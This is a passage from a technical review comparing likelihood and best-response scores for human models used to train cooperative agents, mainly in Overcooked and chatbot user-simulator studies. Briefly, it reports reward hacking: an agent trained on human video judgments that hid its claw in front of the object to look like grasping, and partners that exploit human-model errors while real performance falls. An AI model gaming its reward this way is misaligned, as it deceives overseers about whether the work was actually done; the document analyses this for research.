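Carroll and colleagues had 12 to 17 usable recordings for each kitchen. They used half for the human model and half for the second clone, which served as a stand-in human at test time. They made five versions of each and picked one pair by hand, choosing a stand-in that earned slightly more with a copy of itself than the human model did with its own copy. They reasoned that a real person should be a little better at the game than an imitation of one.

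The researchers compared three main kinds of partner. The first trained through self-play. The second trained in a population of three agents that played with each other, with the worst regularly replaced by a modified copy of the best. The third trained against the cloned human model. When each was paired with the stand-in, the third clearly did best. The other two struggled even to match how well the cloned human model did when it was paired with the stand-in.

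The three kinds of partner then played with 60 real people. The partner trained against the human model earned more than both others in three of the five kitchens, and about as much as the better of them in the other two. An analysis of variance gave F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < .01. F compares the differences between the three kinds of partner with the variation left among games with the same kind, so a value this high would be unlikely if all three were equally good. In pairwise comparisons, the partner trained against the human model did better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained one (p < .01).

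These figures leave out 41 games. Some recordings were broken, and in other games the player made no attempt to cook and mostly watched the AI or got in its way, perhaps to see what it would do. Carroll and colleagues identified these games by hand after the study. With the uncooperative players included, F(2, 250) falls to 4.10. The paper again reports p < .01, but the correct value is about .018. The lead over the population-trained partner remained significant, while the lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = .06). The second analysis is arguably closer to the score one would want, because some real partners are obstructive.

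The effect was weaker with real players than with the stand-in. One likely reason is that people, unlike the stand-in, adjusted to the self-play agents' habits. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the researchers improved their training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations.

#### How well each agent predicted the players

Carroll and colleagues also used the games from the user study to test how well each agent predicted people's actions. They measured each agent's cross-entropy on the actions people took when playing with the AI partners. The cloned model and the stand-in predicted these actions fairly well, but the self-play and population-trained agents predicted them poorly.

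The true gap was even larger than the measured one. The self-play agents were often sure that the person would take a different action, and gave the real one a probability close to zero. To keep the calculation from overflowing, the researchers raised any probability below 0.001 to 0.001, which limits the loss on a single action to about 6.9 nats. This reduced the measured loss most for the self-play and population-trained agents.

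Here the two scores agreed. The cloned model predicted people better than the self-play agent did, and its best response earned more with people than the self-play agent, which is its own best response. The likelihood test was also demanding because it used people's games with AI partners instead of the original recordings of two people playing together, so it covered some of the unusual situations that a new partner creates.

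But this comparison was easy. Only one of the two models had learned from human data, so almost any reasonable measure would have ranked them correctly. In its tests with real players, the study used only one model fitted to human recordings. It therefore doesn't show whether likelihood would have picked the better of two such models, which is the choice people building human models usually face.

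The cloned model may instead have succeeded because it behaves more randomly than a self-play agent and so exposed its partner to more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because training in a population should also have made partners more robust, but it didn't help. They couldn't rule it out, though, and a population of three agents isn't a very strong test.

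#### Two kitchens with a poor human model

In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, players do well by passing things across a counter. The cloned cooks were bad at this, and when paired with their own copies, they scored much lower than people did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training against the human model helped less there because the partner had learned to play with a clumsier cook than the one it met.

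This fits the idea that a better human model gives a better partner, but it isn't evidence about likelihood, because the model's problem showed up in the reward it earned with its copy. The main cross-entropy comparison averaged over all the games, so it doesn't show whether the model also predicted people worse in these two kitchens.

#### The planner that got stuck

In two kitchens, Carroll and colleagues also tried a partner that searched ahead for the best sequence of moves instead of using reinforcement learning. It used a human model to predict what the other cook would do. To keep the search manageable, they made the human model and the stand-in always take their most probable action.

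The planner did well when it searched with the stand-in's exact policy. When it searched with the human model instead and then played with the stand-in, the two cooks often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing.

The planner used a human model that always took its most probable action. Restricting a model in this way leaves its accuracy unchanged, but its likelihood becomes infinitely bad the first time the person does something else. The planner's human model therefore had a terrible likelihood as well as a terrible best-response score, and measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The same recordings produced a useful partner when the model kept its randomness and the partner learned by reinforcement learning.

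### Nearly equal loss, very different cooks

Three years later, Yang and colleagues found a much clearer conflict in the same game. They wanted human models that would work in kitchens they had no recordings of. They thought people play more like experts than like someone pressing buttons at random, so they trained a self-play agent on a huge variety of small kitchens and used its network weights as the starting point for behaviour cloning. They compared this with a plain clone that started from random weights. A third version kept the self-play agent's weights fixed except in the last layer.

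All three learned from the same 40 games between two copies of a simulated human. The simulated human plans a sensible route to its next goal, but at each step it waits with probability ½, because real players of this fast game spend about half their time standing still. The researchers then tested everything in five new kitchens, from easy to hard.

| Human model | Cross-entropy in the new kitchens | Reward with its own copy | Its best response with the simulated human |
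|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | 1.60 | zero in all five | worse than the self-play agent |
| Clone started from self-play | 1.70 | fairly close to the human's | among the best |
| The same, only the last layer retrained | 1.61 | fairly close to the human's | among the best |
| Self-play agent | far higher | far above the human's | in between |

The plain clone had the lowest cross-entropy, though its lead over the version with fixed layers was negligible. But two plain clones in a kitchen would start on the task, then get stuck and never serve a soup.

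Yang and colleagues found the reason by separating the steps in which the human waited from the others. On the waiting steps, the plain clone's loss was lower than that of the true simulated human, because the clone gave waiting too high a probability. This raised the clone's loss on the steps in which the human acted, which are the steps that produce soup. The models that started from self-play gave waiting about the right probability.

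A rough calculation shows how little these losses say about cooking. Suppose a model ignores the kitchen completely, and always gives waiting a probability of ½ and each of the other five actions 1/10. For a human who waits half of the time, its expected cross-entropy is

½ ln 2 + ½ ln 10 ≈ 1.50

A model that guessed uniformly among the six actions would have a loss of 1.79 nats. If the reported losses are in nats, as is usual, that is lower than the losses of all three clones in the new kitchens. So the study compared three poor predictors, and small differences in their losses were unlikely to identify the best one for training.

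Best-response performance distinguished the models much better. The partners trained against the two models that started from self-play scored highest with the simulated human in almost all of the five kitchens, though sometimes only narrowly. These partners tended to keep out of the human's way, while the self-play agent often forced the human to change course.

The plain clone's partner earned less with the simulated human than the self-play agent did, even though the self-play agent is by far the worst predictor of the four. Every partner in this comparison began training with the self-play agent's weights, so the plain clone's partner started as a competent cook. Training against the clone made it worse at working with the simulated human.

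Carroll and colleagues had found the opposite, with the cloned model's partner beating the self-play agent. Differences between the clones probably explain this. The earlier clones received a short handmade summary of a kitchen they had been trained on, while the later ones received a full map of 910 numbers and had to play in kitchens that were not in their training data. Cloning from human data therefore does not guarantee a better training partner than self-play.

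The study's main weakness is that its test-time human was a program. The program is an efficient planner that pauses a lot, so a model that starts from expert play already has most of what it needs to imitate it. Real people also choose bad routes and forget what they were doing. Yang and colleagues did try two other simulated humans in preliminary runs and got similar results.

Setting up those simulated humans led to the same kind of conflict when they were tested on recordings of real players. The version used in the main experiment had a cross-entropy of 1.62 on the recordings. Another version was tuned to earn as much reward as people do. It matched their results, but it waited in only 4% of steps and predicted their individual actions very badly, with a cross-entropy of 3.19.

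### Chatbots trained with different users

The experiment by Suh and colleagues is the most direct test so far with language models. They built four user simulators from the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The basic role-player got a goal and instructions to act like a human user. A second role-player opened each conversation with a real user's message and made up the rest. A third did the same but also received a random personality, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The researchers trained only the fourth, the fitted simulator, to predict what real users wrote, using about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models.

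They then trained one small assistant, with 3 billion parameters, against each simulator. Each training run took about three days and 100,000 simulated conversations.

#### What people preferred

The 283 participants wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with the help of two anonymous assistants. After each message, they saw a reply from each assistant, chose the better one and explained why. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply, for at least five turns in total. The study included the untrained assistant and the ones trained with the basic role-player and with the fitted simulator.

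| Comparison | Win rate of the first-named assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted simulator against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Fitted simulator against basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |
| Basic role-player against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |

Training with the basic role-player made no detectable difference to real people, while training with the fitted simulator made a modest but clear one. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fitted simulator as more personal and more aware of context, although some found its responses too long. They described the one trained with the role-player as thorough but stiff, with heavy use of bullet points.

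The win rate differs from the reward for a whole conversation with one partner. The conversation continued from whichever reply the participant preferred, so each assistant often had to continue from the other's reply. An assistant that asks a good question so it can give a better answer later might lose the vote on the question and never get to give the answer. The intervals also reflect only the variation between conversations. There was one training run for each combination of simulator and starting model, so chance differences between training runs could also have affected the results.

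#### Results without live participants

People tested the assistants from only two of the four simulators. To test all four, Suh and colleagues used WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 difficult conversations with real users. The assistant reads a conversation and writes the next reply, and language models check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements. The table gives the percentage of requirements each assistant met, followed by its scores out of 100 in conversations with a simulated user.

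| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with real openings | Trained with personalities | Trained with fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 51.1 | 53.6 | 56.6 | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player with personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
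| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

On WildBench, each attempt to make the role-player more realistic raised the assistant's score, but none raised it as much as the fitted simulator did. In direct comparisons, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator beat the untrained one 68.4% of the time and the one trained with the basic role-player 63.9% of the time. The order was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with an even smaller assistant.

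The fitted simulator's advantage over the basic role-player depended on the task. It raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. The user study covered only writing, where the choice of simulator seems to matter most. WildBench also draws on WildChat, so the fitted simulator had learned from the population of users that the benchmark represents, though not from the same conversations.

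Testing an assistant with its own training partner as the simulated user can be misleading. When the basic role-player was the user, the assistant trained with it and the one trained with the fitted simulator were almost level, at 88.5 and 88.7. When the fitted simulator was the user, they were almost ten points apart. In the last row, the user is a simulator fitted to later conversations with other chatbots, and the assistant trained with the original fitted simulator still led by six points.

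Even so, these scores don't reliably predict what people will prefer. Training the assistant with the basic role-player raised its score by about 12 points when either fitted simulator acted as the user, but real people saw no improvement.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user, by having it write single replies within recorded conversations and rewarding the good ones. On WildBench, it tied with the assistant trained with the fitted simulator, winning 49.3% of the time, and beat all of the assistants trained with role-players. WildBench suits this method because it also asks for a single reply to a recorded conversation. When the assistants held whole conversations with simulated users, the one trained with the fitted simulator led by 0.9 to 2.2 points. Nobody tested the simulator-free assistant with live participants.

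#### Did perplexity predict the better assistant?

For fitted simulators of three sizes, Suh and colleagues report both perplexity on held-out conversations and the quality of the resulting assistant on WildBench.

| Size of fitted simulator | Perplexity | Requirements met by its assistant | Assistant's win rate against untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.85 | 60.7% | 67.9% |
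| 14 billion | 4.22 | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| 32 billion | 4.01 | 64.8% | 75.0% |

The two scores ranked the three simulators in the same order, as one would hope, since the simulators belong to the same model family and learned from the same data in the same way. They probably make similar kinds of errors, with the larger ones making fewer.

However, the larger drop in cross-entropy came with the smaller gain in the assistant's performance. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters lowered the cross-entropy by about 0.14 nats per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), but the assistant trained with the larger simulator won only 51.9% of direct comparisons, which is within the margin of error. Going from 14 to 32 billion lowered it by only 0.05 nats, but the win rate was 56.8%, a significant improvement. Someone who had stopped at 14 billion because the cross-entropy was levelling off would have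 missed most of the benefit, though three simulators with one training run each are too few to tell whether this pattern is real.

Making the role-players larger had no such effect. Suh and colleagues took the role-player with personalities and replaced its underlying model with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The assistants trained against these versions met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements, compared with 57.7% before, and neither change significantly improved the win rate. A more capable language model writes more fluent messages, but messages from real users are often not fluent.

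The role-players' perplexities would be useful because the study's main result is the difference between role-playing and fitted simulators. The paper gives perplexities only for the underlying language models, before and after they learned from real users. The 14-billion-parameter model's perplexity fell from 7.43 to 4.22. The 7.43 is for the same model that played the basic role-player, but without the role-playing instructions, so it is at best a hint that the role-player would also have predicted people worse.

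Likelihood is also awkward to compute for these role-players. They generate reasoning before each message, so the probability of a message is an average over all the reasoning that could have come before it. A fitted simulator generates the message directly, so the message's probability is easy to compute.

To compare all of the simulators, Suh and colleagues replayed real conversations and measured nine kinds of similarity between the simulated and real messages. Some of these correlated with the quality of the assistant, including similarity in meaning, in message length and in when the simulator ended the conversation. The role-players almost never ended a conversation by themselves. Other measures, such as word length and capitalisation, had no clear connection with the assistant's quality. With so few simulators and nine measures, a few would correlate with it by chance, and the researchers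 advise against relying on any single measure.

### Where the scores agreed and disagreed

Each of these four studies lacks one part of the complete comparison, which would be to fit two or more human models to real people, measure each model's likelihood, and then test a partner trained on each model with live participants.

| Experiment | Human models compared | Better likelihood | Better partner | Result | Who tested the partner |
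|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions game, 2014 | Student models with 10 and 20 states | 20 states | 10 states | Disagreed | Recorded players, by importance sampling |
| Overcooked, 2019 | Cloned model and self-play agent | Cloned model | Cloned model | Agreed | 60 live players |
| Overcooked, 2022 | Plain clone and clone started from self-play | Plain clone, by 0.10 | Clone started from self-play | Disagreed | Simulated human |
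| Overcooked, 2022 | Plain clone and self-play agent | Plain clone, by far | Self-play agent | Disagreed | Simulated human |
| Chatbots, 2026 | Fitted simulators of three sizes | Largest | Largest | Agreed | WildBench |
| Chatbots, 2026 | Basic role-player and fitted simulator | Not measured for the role-player | Fitted simulator | Not both measured | 283 live participants |

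## What besides the human model changes the score?

A best-response score S(M, r) depends on both the human model M and the recipe r used to train a partner against it. A better recipe can raise the score of a mediocre human model, and changing the recipe may reverse the ranking of two human models.

### What goes into the recipe

The optimiser and the length of training determine how close the partner gets to a true best response. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained each Overcooked partner for a billion time steps. Yancheng Liang and colleagues used 100 or 150 million steps for the same game in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. A partner probably needs longer to learn to work with an erratic human model, so a short training run can put such a model at a disadvantage even if it is the more realistic one.

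Both studies used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a soup served 100 steps from now worth 37% of one served now. The score counts both in full, so the partner trains for a slightly different goal from the one the test measures.

The starting policy affects the score because training rarely removes every habit the partner began with. A partner that starts from self-play, as in the study by Carroll and colleagues, keeps its self-play habits wherever they don't reduce its reward with the human model. The annealing schedule, which sets how quickly the human model replaces the partner's copy of itself in training, has a similar effect. If the human model comes in late, the partner stays close to the self-play agent, and every human model's score moves towards the floor.

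Untrained agents rarely serve a soup by chance, so researchers often add small rewards for intermediate actions. Strouse and colleagues gave one point for each tomato put in a pot and 20 for each soup served. Liang and colleagues rewarded picking up dishes and soups during the first 100 million steps of training.

In conversation, a judge replaces the game's reward, and a partner can exploit both the judge and the human model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of this kind, describes an agent trained to grasp objects using people's choices between video clips. The people saw the scene from only one angle, so the agent learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. Using the same judge for all user simulators makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the problem, because a judge that overrates long replies will do more damage with a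 simulator that doesn't model users getting tired of them.

### Ties between best responses

Suppose a kitchen has two pots and the human model always uses the top one. Partner A always brings onions to the top pot. Partner B brings them to whichever pot the other cook has started to fill. A and B make the same moves when paired with the human model. In this invented example, real people start with the top pot in 60% of games and the bottom pot in 40%.

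| | With the human model | With people using the top pot | With people using the bottom pot | Average with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner A | 200 | 200 | 100 | 160 |
| Partner B | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Both partners are best responses to the same human model, so the model's score could be anything from 160 to 200. Training against the model can't favour B over A, because the two behave identically with it. The score therefore depends on the starting weights, the random seed and any behaviour left over from self-play.

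A cloned model gives every action some probability, so exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause the same problem. If the model used the bottom pot in 1% of games, partner A would score 199 points with it and partner B 200. With a difference that small, training could easily produce either partner, although their scores with people are 40 points apart. It therefore makes sense to train several partners against each human model and report the range of their scores as well as the average.

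### How training exploits a human model's errors

Early in training, a partner learns things that raise its reward with the human model and would also raise it with people, such as carrying onions to a pot. As it tries other moves, some lead to situations where the human model is more helpful than a person would be. This error in the model raises the partner's reward just as a real opportunity would, so reinforcement learning makes those moves more frequent. The partner then spends more of each game in such situations and adapts the rest of its behavior to them.

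If the human model is instead less helpful than people in some situation, the partner learns to avoid that situation. The partner misses an opportunity, but it doesn't come to depend on help that people won't give.

Further training can lower the score, as in another invented example where the partner learns to wait at the counter for the other cook to bring a dish instead of cooking. Ordinary cooking earns 0.5 points per step with anyone. Waiting earns 1 point per step with the human model, which always brings a dish, but 0.1 with people.

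| Share of a 400-step game spent waiting | Reward with the human model | Reward with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| Half | 300 | 120 |
| All | 400 | 40 |

The exact best response to this human model always waits and earns 40 points with people. A partner whose training stopped early would earn more, so a weak optimiser can make the model look better than it is.

A human model can have errors without causing such a fall. If its errors were independent of partner quality and both were normally distributed, selecting partners more strictly by their reward with the model would still raise their expected reward with people, though more slowly than if the model had no errors. The reward with people falls when the exploit replaces something useful, as waiting replaces cooking here.

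The clearest measurement comes from a related problem, where the learned model predicts people's judgments instead of their actions. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play video games for a reward predicted by a model of human preferences. When they kept this model fixed, the predicted reward could keep rising while the actual game score collapsed.

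In Overcooked, Liang and colleagues trained a partner that received a summary of the other cook's style as an extra input. It learned faster than their standard partner, but its reward in one kitchen peaked and then fell with further training. They attributed the drop to overfitting to the part of the model that produced the summary. The main user studies by Carroll, Strouse and Liang tested only finished partners, so those studies can't show when the reward with real people peaks.

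### Remedies, and what they do to a comparison

Following Ross and Bagnell, the most direct remedy is to refit the human model on new games that people play with the current partner. In the Atari experiments, agents trained with a fixed preference model never did significantly better than agents whose model kept learning from new human judgments, and in three games they did much worse. Even with refitting, performance dropped temporarily in some runs while the predicted reward rose, especially when the judgments were noisy.

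*Improving Behavioural Cloning with Human-Driven Dynamic Dataset Augmentation* (2022) describes a similar remedy for the clone's own mistakes. A person takes over from the cloned agent during a game and shows it how to get out of a difficult situation. This could help a cloned cook that gets stuck in a corner, but it wouldn't show how people react to an unfamiliar partner.

Refitting human models on new games makes them harder to compare, because each model's partner gets into different situations and so produces different data. After two rounds, the comparison is between two datasets as well as two models. Refitting every model on the new games from all the partners avoids this.

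Another remedy is to fit an ensemble of human models and choose one at random for each training game. An exploit that works on only one model then earns less reward. Knott and colleagues (2021), as cited by Strouse and colleagues, found that training with several clones made partners more robust with unfamiliar agents. But models fitted to the same recordings may share errors. The score also applies to the ensemble as a whole, so each candidate should get an ensemble of the same size.

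A penalty can also keep the partner close to known behaviour. Training then maximises

J(P, M) − λ · D(P, P₀)

where P₀ is a reference policy, such as a cloned human in the partner's seat, D measures how far the partner departs from it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a very large λ, every partner ends up as a copy of P₀, and all human models get the same score. A moderate λ prevents some exploitation but also hides some real differences between models. Someone who plans to use a penalty in the finished system should include it when scoring the models, because a model that is easy to exploit may be good enough with the penalty in place.

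### Does a high score mean that a model resembles people?

Strouse and colleagues trained good partners without human data. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, starts with 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random seeds. From each agent's training, it keeps the untrained network, a version that earns about half the final reward, and the finished agent. The 96 resulting policies vary in skill and in habits, such as which way to walk around a counter. The method then freezes them and trains a partner to do well with all of them.

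The researchers compared this partner with a self-play agent, a partner from a population of 32 agents that learned together, and a partner trained against a model that imitates human play. They used the same learning algorithm and network design for all the partners. In the user study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of partners.

The Fictitious Co-Play partner scored higher with people than the clone-trained partner (t(1707) = 7.8, p < 0.001) and the other two partners. The clone-trained partner scored higher than the self-play agent, as in the earlier study by Carroll and colleagues. People preferred the Fictitious Co-Play partner to the clone-trained one, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047).

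The pool is in effect a human model that picks one of its 96 policies at the start of each game. A third of those policies are untrained networks, so it would probably predict people badly, yet it had a higher best-response score than a model fitted to people. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model resembles people in general.

The pool may still resemble people in ways that matter to a partner. People moved rarely in the test games, and a partner trained only with expert agents isn't used to someone who stands in the way. The unfinished agents in the pool provide that experience. A partner trained without them delivered 4.7 soups per game with a cloned stand-in for a person, compared with 10.6 for the full method. The full method's partner also used both pots about as evenly as people did, while every other partner in the main comparison strongly preferred one.

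#### Partners with other goals

All the agents in that pool learned to earn the game's reward, but people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen that accepts onion soup and tomato soup, with the tomatoes further away. Every agent in its Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to make onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the partner trained with that pool added onions, which made the soup worthless.

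Yu and colleagues' method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, adds agents with other preferences to the pool. It gives random positive or negative values to events such as picking up a tomato, then trains one agent to maximise this hidden reward alongside another that maximises the game's reward. After removing near-duplicates, it trains the final partner against the enlarged pool. They report that this partner earned higher rewards than their baselines when paired with learned human models, scripted cooks and real people.

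They also prove that for any fixed human policy, some hidden reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only its own policy. This guarantee is weak because a hidden reward of zero satisfies it, since all policies are equally good when nothing earns reward. The proof doesn't show that random preferences produce human-like cooks, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

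#### Generating new partners

Liang and colleagues used a generative model to produce a new training partner for every game. One network compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that describe a player's style, and another uses these numbers and the game so far to predict the player's next action. Choosing new numbers produces a partner with a new style. The recordings can come from people or artificial agents.

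They tested the resulting partners with 80 people in Counter Circuit and a harder version with two ingredients. The table gives the average reward.

| What the partner trained against | Counter Circuit | Two-ingredient kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Generative model of that pool | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Pool with an added reward for variety | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generative model of the more varied pool | 81.1 | 88.3 |
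| Cloned human | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generative model of human recordings | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generative model of the more varied pool, adjusted to human recordings | 91.1 | 93.1 |

In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the clone-trained partner earned more than twice as much as the Fictitious Co-Play partner, the opposite of what Strouse and colleagues had found. The Fictitious Co-Play pool had 8 agents instead of 32, but this probably explains only part of the reversal, because when Strouse and colleagues reduced their own pool to 8 agents, deliveries with a cloned stand-in fell only from 10.6 to 9.1. Strouse and colleagues also had less data for their clones, with five recorded games per kitchen to divide between two clones, while the dataset that Liang and colleagues used has 15 games of about the same length for Counter Circuit.

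The training settings in the later study also favoured human data. Partners trained on human data got 150 million steps, while those trained on artificial agents got 100 million. The extra reward for picking up dishes and soups applied to the first 100 million steps, so only the partners trained on human data finished their training without it. The two studies therefore don't settle whether a pool or a clone is the better training partner.

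Which human model does better can depend on the task, even with the same recipe and live participants. The generative model of human recordings did significantly better than the clone in Counter Circuit. In the harder kitchen it did worse, though the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.07).

### Do varied partners simply teach robustness?

Carroll and colleagues couldn't rule out that their cloned cook helped only because it behaved randomly. Most of the later results could have a similar explanation. A partner trained with clumsy, erratic and varied cooks may learn to watch what the other cook does and work around it, whether or not any of those cooks resembles a person.

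Recent work gives this explanation some support. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained artificial partners to avoid particular situations, which forced them to find other ways of cooking. In a test with 40 people, the resulting agent did best in all five original kitchens without learning from human recordings. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* combined varied partners with varied kitchens, and its agent beat five other methods in a test with 73 people, also without human training data. But neither study compared its agent with a clone-trained partner, so neither shows that variety can replace a good human model.

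Variety alone doesn't explain the results either. In the second study, the winning method's pool of agents was about as varied as a Fictitious Co-Play pool. It was less varied than another pool, yet the partner trained against that other pool did worse with people. Random noise also isn't a full substitute for different strategies. Kang and colleagues tested a method that mixes random actions into its training partners. In Counter Circuit, its agents averaged 38 points when paired with separately trained agents of the same kind, compared with 107 for Fictitious Co-Play.

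Two experiments also give direct evidence that human data helps. When Liang and colleagues adjusted their best generative model to human recordings, the reward with people rose from 81.1 to 91.1 in Counter Circuit, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. The rise from 88.3 to 93.1 in the harder kitchen could be chance. Partners that used human data also trained for longer, which may have contributed to both rises. In the chatbot experiment by Suh and colleagues, fitting the simulator to real users helped the assistant more than giving the role-player random personalities.

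The two explanations are compatible. In the example with two pots, a pool in which half the agents always use the top pot and half always use the bottom one would produce partner B. The pool only has to include both situations often enough for the partner to learn what to do in each. No person needs to behave like either kind of agent, and the proportions don't have to be right. Data from people is most useful when nobody knows in advance which situations to include.

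### People who adapt to the partner

The score depends on how much practice participants get. Almost half of the participants in the study by Liang and colleagues called themselves novices at Overcooked, and scores rose as they played more games. Randomizing the order of partners prevents one partner from always meeting the most experienced players. People can also make up for a bad partner by doing more of the work themselves, which narrows the gap between partners' scores.

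A fixed human model never adapts, so the best response to it can be wrong even if the model predicts first encounters perfectly. In the earlier game with two doors, the person picks left with probability 0.6, and meeting at the left door earns 10 points. Suppose meeting at the right door now earns 14. Against a fixed model with the correct probabilities, left earns an average of 6 points per round and right earns 5.6, so the best response always picks left.

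Suppose the person notices after five rounds that the partner always picks the same door, and joins it from then on. Over 20 rounds, always picking left earns 5 × 6 + 15 × 10 = 180 points, and always picking right earns 5 × 5.6 + 15 × 14 = 238. A partner trained against the fixed model never learns that being predictable helps.

A human model that remembers earlier rounds could represent how people get used to a partner, but it would need recordings of them doing so. Recordings of two people playing together show how each adapts to a person who is also adapting, and may not show how people adapt to an AI agent with rigid behavior.

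*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addressed part of the problem with a partner that tracks changes in strategy. The partner groups artificial cooks into types, predicts what each type would do next, and gives more weight to the types whose predicted actions match what the other cook does. After every step it also spreads a little weight evenly over all types, so a type it had almost ruled out can quickly regain weight.

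A version without this redistribution failed to adjust and lost reward when the researchers replaced the other cook halfway through a game. In a study with 119 people, the full version earned more than both a partner trained with the generative method of Liang and colleagues and an ordinary best response to a pool. With unfamiliar artificial cooks in a Forced Coordination kitchen, however, the ordinary best response did better. The method prepares a partner to follow a person's changes, but its simulated cooks don't learn from the partner, so the partner has no reason to learn to be predictable.

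### Controls for a fair comparison

The simplest control is to use the same network, starting weights, number of training steps, annealing schedule and reward for every human model. Strouse and colleagues came close to this by changing only the training partners. Kang and colleagues instead followed each earlier method's official implementation, so training ranged from 30 million to 3 billion steps, and they tuned their own method's settings separately for each environment. That is reasonable for comparing complete methods, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of a human model.

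Using the same training recipe for every partner can still favor one human model over another. A learning rate chosen for a predictable clone may be too high for an erratic one. Researchers can allow for this by giving every model the same number of tuning runs and picking the best run by a rule that is set beforehand and doesn't involve the final test participants. Repeating the comparison with a second recipe would show whether the ranking depends on the first.

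The test also needs to stay the same. Strouse and colleagues ran the game at 5 steps per second, while Carroll and colleagues ran it at about 6.7, which gives people less time for each move. Li and colleagues had to slow their agents down because the game ran at 10 steps per second and people typically acted only three or four times per second.

Testing the robustness explanation requires a non-human training partner that is as random as the human model. One can replace some of a self-play agent's moves with random ones until its average entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are, matches the clone's. If the clone averages 1 nat and the self-play agent otherwise always takes its preferred action, the agent should choose uniformly among all six actions in about 32% of steps.

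This control would still be faster and more skilled than most people. A stricter version would also match how often the clone waits and roughly how much reward it earns when paired with a copy of itself. If the clone's partner still did better with people, the lead would have to come from something more specific in the clone's behaviour than its randomness, pace or skill.

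## What do held-out tasks add?

In the game with two doors, Models 2 and 3 had the same best-response score, although Model 3 greatly overestimated the probability that the person would go left. A second task distinguishes them by letting the partner skip the doors and take a safe option that earns the pair 7 points whatever the person does. The person still picks left with probability 0.6, so the safe option is the best choice.

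| | Doors only: best response picks | Reward with the person | With the safe option: best response picks | Reward with the person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | right | 4 | safe option | 7 | 5.5 |
| Model 2 | left | 6 | safe option | 7 | 6.5 |
| Model 3 | left | 6 | left | 6 | 6 |

Under Model 3, going left is worth 9.9 points, so its best response goes left instead of taking the safe option, and earns 6 points with the person. Model 1 still favours the wrong door, but values it at only 6 points. Its partner therefore takes the safe option for 7 points, and the model's error doesn't lower the partner's score. Model 3, which tied for first on the original task, comes last on the new one.

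A task tests only the facts about people that its reward depends on. The task with only the two doors tests whether a model gives the left door a probability above 0.5. Adding the safe option tests whether the model gives each door a probability below 0.7. Only a model that gives the left door a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 leads to the best choice on both tasks, and more tasks with the same payoffs wouldn't narrow that range.

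Tasks with different payoffs, such as safe options worth 5.9 and 6.1, would together narrow the range to between 0.59 and 0.61. But a model just outside that range would lose only 0.1 points per door step, so detecting that loss would take a great many games with people.

### Training on the new task or only on the old ones

The example assumes that someone trains a new partner for the task with the safe option. One could also keep the old partner and test how well it performs on that task, but this would measure something different.

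In a retraining test, researchers use the existing human model to train a partner on the new task. This tests whether the model still predicts people well enough on that task. In a transfer test, they train the partner only on the old tasks and then evaluate it on the new one. This also tests whether the partner's skills carry over. S(M) describes a transfer test because BR(M) comes from the training tasks.

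In the door example, transferring the partner and retraining it give different rankings. A transferred partner was never trained with the safe option, so it has no information about that option's reward. If it keeps choosing its usual door, Models 1, 2 and 3 score 4, 6 and 6, the same as before, and the new task adds no information. Retraining gives scores of 7, 7 and 6.

When a retraining test gives a low score, the partner's reward with the human model on the new task helps to identify the likely cause. If that reward is high, the model is probably wrong about how people behave on that task. If it is also low, either reinforcement learning failed or the model can't do the task. Human models can fail badly in new surroundings, as when the plain clone of Yang and colleagues never served a soup in any of five unseen kitchens.

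In a transfer test, the partner may also fail because it cannot handle the new kitchen, and would do so even if it had trained with a perfect human model. A useful control is to train another partner on the old tasks with the stand-in human itself. If that partner also fails on the new task, the low score is weak evidence about the human model's quality.

Which design is better depends on how people will use the human model. A company that trains a separate partner for every site needs the retraining test. A chatbot gets requests that nobody trained it on, so the transfer test is closer to how it is used.

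### What varied tasks achieve without a human model

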